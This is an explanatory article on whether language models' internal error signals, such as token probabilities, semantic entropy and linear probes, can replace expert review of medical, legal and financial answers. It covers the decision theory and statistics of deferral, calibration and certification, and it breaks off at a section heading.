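# Can a language model's internal error signals replace domain experts in medical, legal and financial question answering?

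## What the signals are and what experts do

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Both the activations and the probabilities carry some information about whether the finished answer is wrong. An internal signal is any number derived from them to estimate whether the answer is wrong. Hospitals, law firms and banks have reason to want such signals because a model can produce far more answers in a day than a domain expert, such as a clinician, lawyer or financial analyst, has time to read.

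*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis. In a longer version of the consultation, the patient also mentions watery diarrhoea, and a wife and daughter who fell ill after the same restaurant lunch, and the diagnosis is acute gastroenteritis.

The model wrote "appendicitis" in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.3204 for "append", 0.9722 for "icit" and 0.9999 for "is". The first token determines which disease the model names. The other two mostly complete the spelling, since little else can follow "append". Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.76, which suggests fairly high confidence because it includes the two spelling tokens. Multiplying them gives 0.31, the probability of the whole word. Taking the largest, as one published method does,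 gives 0.9999.

Ren and colleagues then sampled fifteen answers to the same complaint. Ten were appendicitis, three acute gastroenteritis and two viral gastroenteritis. Self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is therefore 0.67. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers vary in meaning, is 0.86 on a scale from 0 (one meaning) to 2.71 (fifteen meanings). The model wrote that it "would rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer as 60", which the paper treats as a self-rated confidence of 60 out of 100.

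Two more signals require a further step. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when we show it its own diagnosis and ask whether the diagnosis is true. For a probe, we feed the model's activations at the word "appendicitis" to a small classifier trained on answers known to be right or wrong.

All the readings in the example are moderate except the 0.9999. Whether to refer a patient with moderate readings to a doctor depends on how often this model is wrong at such readings, which can only be measured on cases with known diagnoses.

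### Three expert tasks

A signal could take over three quite different pieces of an expert's work: labelling, checking and certifying.

Labelling means reading stored answers and recording which are right, so that a developer can use the labels to train or test a detector. In a typical example, *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, two senior radiologists with 14 and 12 years of experience trained a medical student to grade GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers to questions about medical images, and the student referred doubtful answers to them. Sometimes researchers check answers against an answer key instead. Exam questions come with one, which is why so much of the research uses exams.

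Checking means reading an individual answer before somebody relies on it, and it continues for as long as the service runs. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* that token probabilities could help users find the answers that need expert review. The saving comes from the answers that experts then skip. Deferral means passing a case to a human instead of answering it automatically, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the expense of a review.

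Certifying a system means vouching that it errs rarely enough overall for a hospital or a bank to use it. Because this is a claim about an error rate, a signal from a single answer can't establish it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, built a medical question-answering system that withholds its least trustworthy answers and guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among the rest stays below a chosen ceiling. They set the cut-off using questions with known answers, and the guarantee holds only if those questions come from the same distribution as the ones the system later receives. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate the system on its own case mix, and recalibrate it when that mix changes. The signals determine how many questions the system can answer under the ceiling, but the evidence that its error rate stays below the ceiling comes from labelled data.

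A signal can be good enough for one of these tasks and useless for another. For example, a clinic with time to check fifty answers a day could use a signal that only ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but a regulator couldn't use it to estimate how many of the unread answers are wrong.

### From a prompt to token probabilities

The model first splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for token $t$ at layer $l$ is called an activation, written $h_{l,t}$. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. Both have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation, or about 131,000 numbers for every token.

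From the last layer's vector at the latest token, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_i$. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user or provider sets the temperature $T$. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the top candidate; higher values spread it across more candidates. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ren and colleagues sampled their fifteen answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the top candidate. This may be why two thirds of the answers agreed although "append" had a probability of only 0.32.

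The model outputs the probability of a token given the text so far. This probability does not directly estimate whether a diagnosis is true.

### The signals

The simplest signal is answer-token probability. On a multiple-choice question it is the probability of the letter that the model chose, and Bentegeac and colleagues read it straight from the provider's interface. A free-text answer has many tokens, so researchers average. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* uses the geometric mean over the $k$ tokens $t_1,\ldots,t_k$ of the answer, given the context $C$:

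$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(t_i \mid t_{<i}, C)\right)$$

For "appendicitis" this is 0.68. The same paper warns that the score may reflect fluency and does not guarantee correctness. Azaria and Mitchell make the related criticism that the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are.

Entropy takes in the alternatives as well as the choice:

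$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four answer letters have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. For longer answers, one can average the entropy over all tokens or measure it at one token. *The First Token Knows (2026)* uses only the first token, which requires a single run of the model, and recommends this measure as a first filter because it takes little compute.

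P(True) goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters propose answers and then judge them as "(A) True" or "(B) False". The signal is the probability of the "True" option, whatever the model would go on to write. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, ask a yes/no question about medical answers and rescale so that the two replies add up to one:

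$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, with typical values near 50%. Adding examples helped, but whoever writes them has to know the right answers. Self-rated confidence differs from P(True) in that the model writes its confidence out as text.

Self-consistency needs no probabilities at all. With $K$ sampled answers $y_1,\ldots,y_K$ and the commonest answer $y_c$, it is

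$$SC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[y_k = y_c]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some papers vary this. Mishra and colleagues draw three samples and count how many match the answer that the model gives at temperature zero.

Counting matches breaks down in free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, answered this with a method that three of them had first proposed in 2023. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each entails the other, a test that a second language model performs. Then they compute entropy over the groups:

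$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, which one can estimate from token probabilities or from the share of samples in the group. The measure is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which vary between runs of the same question. For example, a model may correctly answer that the cancer drug sotorasib acts on the protein variant KRAS G12C in one run, then answer G12D in the next.

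Grouping the answers involves judgement. Viral gastroenteritis is a kind of gastroenteritis, but acute gastroenteritis isn't always viral, so a strict two-way test keeps them apart and the fifteen diagnoses above have a semantic entropy of 0.86. A doctor who counted them as the same illness would get 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which the test separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and marked a correct answer as doubtful. Multiple-choice answers need no grouping, so semantic entropy becomes ordinary entropy over the sampled letters.

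A linear probe is a logistic regression on an activation vector:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h_{l,t} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Azaria and Mitchell built one of the early truth probes with a slightly larger classifier, a small neural network. They trained it on 6,084 true and false statements, and it classified statements on unseen topics with 71% to 83% accuracy. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) describes how to label a model's own answers by asking it questions with known answers, comparing each reply with the key, and recording a 1 or a 0. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trains one probe this way and another to predict whether semantic entropy is high. The second probe needs no answer key,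 but it learns to predict scatter in the model's answers rather than error. Both probes read the last token before the answer begins, so a system could defer a question without answering it.

| Signal | Extra cost per answer | Labels needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | None | None |
| Entropy over tokens | None, if the alternatives' probabilities are available | None |
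| P(True) | One short query | None, or a few examples in the prompt |
| Self-consistency | Several more full answers | None |
| Semantic entropy | Typically five to fifteen full answers, plus comparisons of their meaning | None |
| Linear probe | Negligible once trained, but requires access to activations | A training set of right and wrong answers |

The last column covers only the score. For every signal, setting the threshold for sending a case to a clinician requires labelled cases, and *The First Token Knows* recommends setting it separately for each domain.

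### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90. The six most confident answers are right and the other four are wrong.

AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. There are 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer here, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in every pair. The AUROC is therefore a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An expert with time to check four answers would catch every error by starting with the lowest confidence.

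Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed frequency: of all answers at 80%, 80% should be right. To measure it, one sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence. This is the expected calibration error (ECE), in which $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

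With ten bins of equal width, all ten answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Their mean confidence is 0.945 and their accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.345, which is very bad. A manager who released every answer with a confidence of at least 0.90 would release all four errors.

If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5, and nobody could use the confidence to choose which answers to read. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Mishra and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin. The second method would raise the ECE in this tiny example to 0.387.

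Mishra and colleagues found that their probes' raw scores were severely miscalibrated on medical questions in four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Fitting a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies can repair calibration, but this again requires labelled answers.

### What a probe picks up

Entropy and self-consistency measure uncertainty in a model's output, so they can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. Those 100 wrong answers had a self-consistency of 1 and a vote entropy of 0, the same as the 646 right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help with errors that a model has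 learned from its training data. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold (2026)* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

A model's activations may hold evidence of an error it has just made because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, it picks each token before the sentence is complete. Each token can be plausible when the model picks it and still leave few good ways to finish the sentence. After producing "Pluto is the smallest", for example, GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The activations at the end of the sentence reflect the whole statement, and a classifier can check them for signs of an error.

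The strength of the signal depends on where a probe reads it. Orgad and colleagues tested every layer and token of Mistral-7b-instruct and found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at those tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) give a simple account of what the probe finds. They presented factual and false answers from three general datasets to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged the activation vectors of each group. The difference between the two averages, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, is a single direction in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions. Scoring each answer only by its position along that direction gave a mean AUROC of 0.834. Logistic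 regression on the full vector, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. A neural network, which can also learn curved boundaries, scored within 0.002 of the logistic regression.

Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 comes from handling noise. Some of the numbers in an activation vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth, and a good classifier gives them less weight. The standard correction replaces $\delta$ with $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within each group. With a stabilised estimate of $\Sigma$, the score rose to 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. In medicine, Mishra and colleagues found that the plain difference of averages did as well as their trained probe.

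Lee and colleagues also report that detection falls to 0.499, which is chance level, once they remove $\delta$ from the data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drop follows largely from the algebra. Removing the difference between two averages leaves groups with equal averages, and a logistic regression fitted to such groups gives every number a weight of zero. Their account is better supported by how well the one direction performs by itself and how little the neural network improves on it.

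The value of a probe that measures an average difference between two sets of examples depends on which examples were used. Lee and colleagues' models read supplied answers. When the team applied the direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, the AUROC dropped from 0.943 to 0.477. Directions from different datasets were also nearly at right angles to one another. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports a related limit for chains of arithmetic. Its probes detected corrupted material in the prompt almost perfectly but were uninformative about whether the final answer was right. A hospital that wants to catch wrong diagnoses would therefore need training examples of wrong diagnoses, preferably ones that its own model has made.

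## What theory requires before a signal can replace a reviewer

Suppose that a doctor's review of an answer costs a clinic 50 dollars, and that a wrong answer that reaches a patient does 5,000 dollars' worth of harm on average. Let $r$ be the probability that a particular answer is wrong, given everything the system has measured about it. Releasing the answer unread has an expected cost of $5{,}000\,r$ dollars. A review costs 50 dollars, if we assume for now that the doctor catches every error. Releasing is therefore cheaper when

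$$5{,}000\,r < 50, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r < \frac{50}{5{,}000} = 1\%$$

Under Chow's rule, an answer goes to a reviewer when its probability of being wrong exceeds $c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of a review and $L$ is the cost of an error. C. K. Chow set out the rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

The savings can be large. If 900 of 1,000 answers each have a 0.4% chance of being wrong and the other 100 each have an 8% chance, releasing all of them has an expected cost of 58,000 dollars, and reviewing all of them costs 50,000. Under Chow's rule, the clinic releases the 900 and reviews the 100, for an expected total of 23,000 dollars.

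Many clinics couldn't put a price on an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's version with two that need no prices. In one, a clinic sets a ceiling on the error rate among released answers (the selective risk) and releases as many as the ceiling allows. In the other, a clinic whose doctors have time to read only some of the answers fixes the share it releases without review (the coverage) and aims for the lowest selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy in all three versions is to release the answers with the lowest $r$, up to some threshold.

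How low the risk can go depends on the problem. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between risk and coverage when each question has one definite answer and the correct rule is among those the learner can choose from. Under those conditions, a classifier can learn to make no errors on the cases it accepts. Medicine rarely meets these conditions because two diseases can produce the same symptoms, so some risk usually remains at any useful coverage.

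Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold an answer's risk $r$ lies on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a 1% threshold, a clinic doesn't need to distinguish a risk of 0.2% from 0.02%, but it does have to tell 0.8% from 1.2%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A hospital could set one for each specialty, but it would need labelled cases from each.

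### Why a good AUROC is not enough

To apply the 1% rule, the clinic must know how likely an answer at each signal value is to be wrong. That probability depends on the model's overall error rate, which AUROC does not take into account because it measures only how well the signal ranks answers.

A detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half, whatever the model's error rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at three error rates.

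| Model's error rate | Answers not flagged | Wrong answers among them | Error rate among them | Expected cost of releasing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 893 | 2 | 0.22% | 11 dollars |
| 5% | 865 | 10 | 1.16% | 58 dollars |
| 30% | 690 | 60 | 8.7% | 435 dollars |

The clinic can release the unflagged answers only at the 1% error rate. At 5%, reviewing an answer still costs less than the expected harm of releasing it, so the clinic would have to review all 1,000 answers despite the good AUROC.

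A signal with a worse AUROC might serve this clinic better. Suppose another signal marks 40% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones as safe. Its AUROC is only about 0.70. If 5% of answers are wrong, it marks about 380 in 1,000 as safe, and only 0.13% of those are wrong. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, but under a strict threshold only the safest answers can skip review.

Bayes' theorem gives the general condition. If the model's overall error rate is $p$, and a signal value $s$ occurs with frequency $f_W(s)$ among wrong answers and $f_R(s)$ among right ones, then

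$$r(s) = \frac{p\,f_W(s)}{p\,f_W(s) + (1-p)\,f_R(s)}$$

To reduce a 5% error rate to a risk below 1%, the value $s$ must be more than 5.2 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. In the table's example, right answers go unflagged only 4.5 times as often as wrong ones.

If wrong and right answers have the same signal values in the same proportions, $f_W$ and $f_R$ cancel and $r(s) = p$ for every $s$. No threshold could then help, so a clinic would have to release every answer or review every answer. The same can happen within a group of answers, such as the unanimous ones in Wang and colleagues' experiment, 13.4% of which were wrong. At 5,000 dollars an error, releasing one of these answers has an expected cost of 670 dollars, and lowering it would take a different signal or a doctor's review, because no threshold on agreement can distinguish between unanimous answers.

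### Certifying an error rate

To certify a system, somebody has to check a sample of its released answers, because its estimates of $r$ may be wrong. If the estimates were exact, certification wouldn't need experts. The error rate among released answers would be the average of their $r$ values, and, as Chow noted in 1970, one could also calculate it directly from how often the system rejects cases at each threshold.

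Suppose that experts check $n$ randomly chosen released answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, a clean sample has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. By the same arithmetic, showing that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong takes about 300 expert checks that find no errors, even if the signal is very good, because the signal's quality isn't part of the formula.

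In practice, 300 is a minimum. One error in the sample raises the requirement to about 475 checks, and two raise it to about 630. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 300 checks without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would do so only 74% of the time.

The answers that experts check must also be chosen at random. A clinic that defers uncertain answers to experts collects many judgements, but only on answers it did not release. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that show how little such judgements establish about the released answers. If doctors read the least certain 20% of answers and find 70% of them right, the accuracy over all answers could be anywhere from 14% (if every unread answer is wrong) to 94% (if every unread answer is right).

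Signals can still reduce the number of random checks needed to estimate accuracy. Choi and colleagues sort answers into groups by confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its size. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines the groups. They tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, using the model's self-rated confidence. With 200 labels spread in proportion to group size, the estimate typically differed from the true accuracy of 80.54% by 2.46 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping reduced the number of labels needed for the same precision by roughly a fifth. Taking the same number of labels from every group raised the typical error to 4.56 points, because most answers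 fell in a few large groups.

### What conformal methods guarantee

A conformal method turns a signal into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at least as often as the user specifies. For multiple-choice questions, the method can score each option as one minus the probability that the model gives it. A clinic that wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time could collect 99 questions with known answers, compute the score of the right option in each, and use the 90th smallest score as its cut-off. For a new question, the set includes every option that scores no higher than the cut-off.

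The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change their joint distribution. This holds, for example, when all the cases are random draws from the same stream of patients. Under exchangeability, the score of the new question's right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. A new treatment guideline or a different mix of patients can break exchangeability.

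The argument makes no assumption about the quality of the signal. A poor signal makes the answer sets larger, which leaves more for the doctor to decide. But the method needs labelled cases, and stricter guarantees need more of them. For 99% coverage, a clinic needs at least 99 labelled cases, and with fewer the method has to keep every option.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. The rate could be 99% for common complaints and far lower for rare ones. The guarantee also does not hold separately for single-option sets, which are the answers a clinic would most like to release. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions produce single-option sets. The guarantee allows about 100 misses in total, and if all of them fell among those 400, a quarter of the released answers would be wrong.

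For deferral, it is therefore better to control the error of the automatic answers directly. *HyPAC* (2026) describes a way to do this when a model and an expert share the labelling of data. For each possible cut-off on the model's uncertainty, the procedure uses labelled cases to compute an upper confidence bound on the error, then selects the highest cut-off whose bound stays within a tolerance. The model labels the cases below the cut-off and the expert labels the rest. Anyone using such a guarantee should check which answers it covers. In *HyPAC* the tolerance applies to the combined labels, with the expert's counted as correct. If the model labels only 20% of the cases, a 1% tolerance allows 5% of the model's labels to be wrong. The medical system of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, has a stricter target because it limits the error rate among the answers it releases.

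### Combining a few expert labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference is a way to estimate an error rate from a few expert labels and a large number of model scores. Experts label $n$ randomly chosen answers, with $Y = 1$ for a wrong answer and $Y = 0$ for a right one. The system computes a signal $f$ for those answers and for $N$ others that nobody reads. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, extended the original method, which Angelopoulos had introduced with other colleagues earlier that year, by adding a weight $\lambda$ for the signal:

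$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unread}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Say experts find errors in 8% of 200 answers. The signal averages 0.10 on those answers and 0.12 on 20,000 unread ones, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than the rest. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises to 10%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ to 9%. The correction introduces no bias even if the signal is useless, because the signal's two averages have the same expected value.

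When $N$ is very large, the average over unread answers has almost no sampling noise, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

The weight that makes this smallest is $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$. Substituting it gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the signal and the true errors. The number of labels needed for a given precision falls by the same factor. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the labels, so that 840 do the work of 1,000. A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% and leaves 360. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that this is a ceiling for any asymptotically unbiased estimate of an average, once one has rescaled the signal to match observed frequencies. Cleverer statistics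 can't get more out of the same signal.

Correlations of 0.8 are hard to reach when errors are rare. Chen and colleagues give formulas for computing $\rho$ from a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. By these formulas, the detector above, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, would save 48% of the labels when the model is wrong 30% of the time, but only 20% at an error rate of 5%, and 5% at an error rate of 1%. When errors are rare, false alarms outnumber them, which weakens the correlation. The method therefore saves the fewest labels on highly accurate systems, the ones a hospital would be most willing to certify.

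In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a related limit for language models that judge other models' answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model is wrong 5% of the time, a judge that caught every error but wrongly rejected an equal number of right answers would reduce the number of labels needed by 47%.

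Some methods rely on the judge more heavily and use human labels only to measure how often it is wrong. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, accepts right ones with probability $s$ and accepts wrong ones with probability $a$, the model's accuracy is $(q-a)/(s-a)$. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses these rates in a certification test that limits the chance of certifying a bad system and sometimes has more power than direct human checks. But when Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's MMLU-Pro answers, this approach would have needed fewer human labels than a random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even under ideal conditions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but the method would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking. Most judges recognised right answers well, but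 several also accepted many wrong ones. A threshold on an internal signal makes the same two kinds of error, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

#### Assumptions

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions. The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, the predictor must have been trained on separate data, and its inputs must be available for every case.

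The second requirement is easy to break with a probe. A hospital with 300 expert labels might train the probe on them and then use the same 300 to estimate the error rate. The probe would look more accurate on those cases than it is, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with housing prices predicted from satellite images. They also show that when the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown outcome itself, every method gives a biased estimate, including a plain average of the labels. This could happen if doctors report errors mainly when a patient is harmed.

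Experts needn't label every kind of case equally often, as long as each case's probability of being selected for labeling is known. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model's predictions to choose which cases to label, then weights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. The signal guides the choice of cases, but the method still needs experts to label them.

The formula with $1-\rho^2$ also assumes that the best $\lambda$ is known, but in practice one has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ is then less accurate than a plain average of the $n$ labels unless the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50.

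When error rates are very low, experts may find no errors in their sample. $Y$ is then zero for every item, so its covariance with the signal and the estimated $\lambda$ are also zero. The formula gives an error rate of zero with a variance of zero, a certainty that a sample of 200 cannot justify. The certifier has to go back to the $3/n$ bound, and the signal does not reduce the number of expert reviews needed.

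### When experts make mistakes

So far the doctor has been infallible. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches a share $d$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $g$ of right ones by "correcting" them, and that a spoiled answer does as much harm as any other error. A review then costs $c + r(1-d)L + (1-r)gL$, and releasing an answer unread is cheaper when

$$r < \frac{c/L + g}{d + g}$$

With the same prices as before, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and never spoils a right answer raises the threshold from 1% to 1.25%. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of right answers, the threshold rises to about 2.5%. Reviewers' mistakes therefore strengthen the case for automatic release by making review less valuable, without making the model's answers any safer.

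Missed errors make certification harder. If experts notice only 70% of errors and find none in a sample of $n$ answers, the upper bound on the error rate is $3/(0.7n)$, so a claim of "under 1%" takes about 430 checks instead of 300. False alarms, by contrast, inflate the measured error rate. Experts who notice 90% of errors but also reject 2% of right answers would report an error rate of 2.9% for a system whose true rate is 1%.

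One can correct for these rates if one knows them. Choi and colleagues note that when the human checkers' reliability is unknown, a single label per answer is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. Having two experts independently label some of the answers gives some idea of how often they make mistakes, but it won't reveal mistakes they share, such as relying on an outdated guideline that both learned. Prediction-powered inference can't remove shared mistakes either, because it corrects the signal towards the experts' labels and therefore estimates how often experts would call an answer wrong.

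## Tests on questions with known answers: output probabilities in medicine and law

In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and six open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. One prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The team compared the stated confidence with the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. They had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their providers didn't release token probabilities at the time.

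Self-rated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. Typical ratings ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, and they hardly depended on whether the answer was right. GPT-3.5 rated 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones above the best cut-off. Eight of the nine models had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61, and GPT-4o reached 0.70. The probability a model assigned to its answer letter distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. It was generally more informative in models that answered more questions correctly.

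The table shows the results for three of the models as counts per 1,000 answers, assuming an expert reads every answer below the cut-off.

| Model and signal | Wrong answers | Answers sent to an expert | Errors caught | Errors released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, letter probability | 110 | 283 | 96 | 14 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, self-rated confidence | 110 | 384 | 81 | 29 | 5% |
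| GPT-3.5, letter probability | 399 | 455 | 251 | 148 | 27% |
| Phi-3-Mini, letter probability | 435 | 699 | 383 | 52 | 17% |

When GPT-4o's letter probabilities are used to choose which answers an expert reads, the expert finds 87% of the errors (96) by reading 28% of the answers (283). An expert who read 283 answers at random would find about 31 errors. For the two weaker models, the expert has to read about half the answers or more, and the answers released without review are still far too unreliable for a clinic.

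Even GPT-4o's 2% error rate is too high for the clinic in the earlier example, where a review costs 50 dollars and an error 5,000. Releasing one of these answers has an expected cost of about 100 dollars. The rate is this high partly because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise Youden's J, which is the share of right answers that fall above the cut-off minus the share of wrong answers that do. If risk falls steadily as letter probability rises, an answer exactly at this cut-off has the model's average chance of being wrong, which is 11% for GPT-4o. A clinic that applied Chow's 1% rule would need a stricter cut-off and would have to review more than 283 answers.

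Setting a stricter cut-off could be awkward because most of GPT-4o's probabilities are close to 100%. The published cut-off for GPT-4o is itself 100%, rounded to the nearest whole number, so reusing it would require more decimal places. The team also chose the cut-off and measured its performance on the same questions, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new ones. The small number of errors above the cut-off creates more uncertainty than this, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 19 released errors per 1,000 answers.

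Entropy over the answer letters worked as well as the probability of the chosen letter. Perplexity, which is calculated from every token of the reply, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1-70b compared with 0.84 for the letter's probability. Most of those tokens belonged to a fixed template set by the prompt, so they carried little information about the answer.

The team repeated the test on exams from India, mainland China, Taiwan and France, with between 1,079 and 3,413 questions each. Letter probability again beat self-rated confidence, but on the mainland Chinese exam, letter probability's AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. The team attributes this to a shortage of Chinese text in the models' training data. Different prompts and a higher temperature had little effect on the results, although three worked examples raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74.

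### Self-rated confidence in newer models

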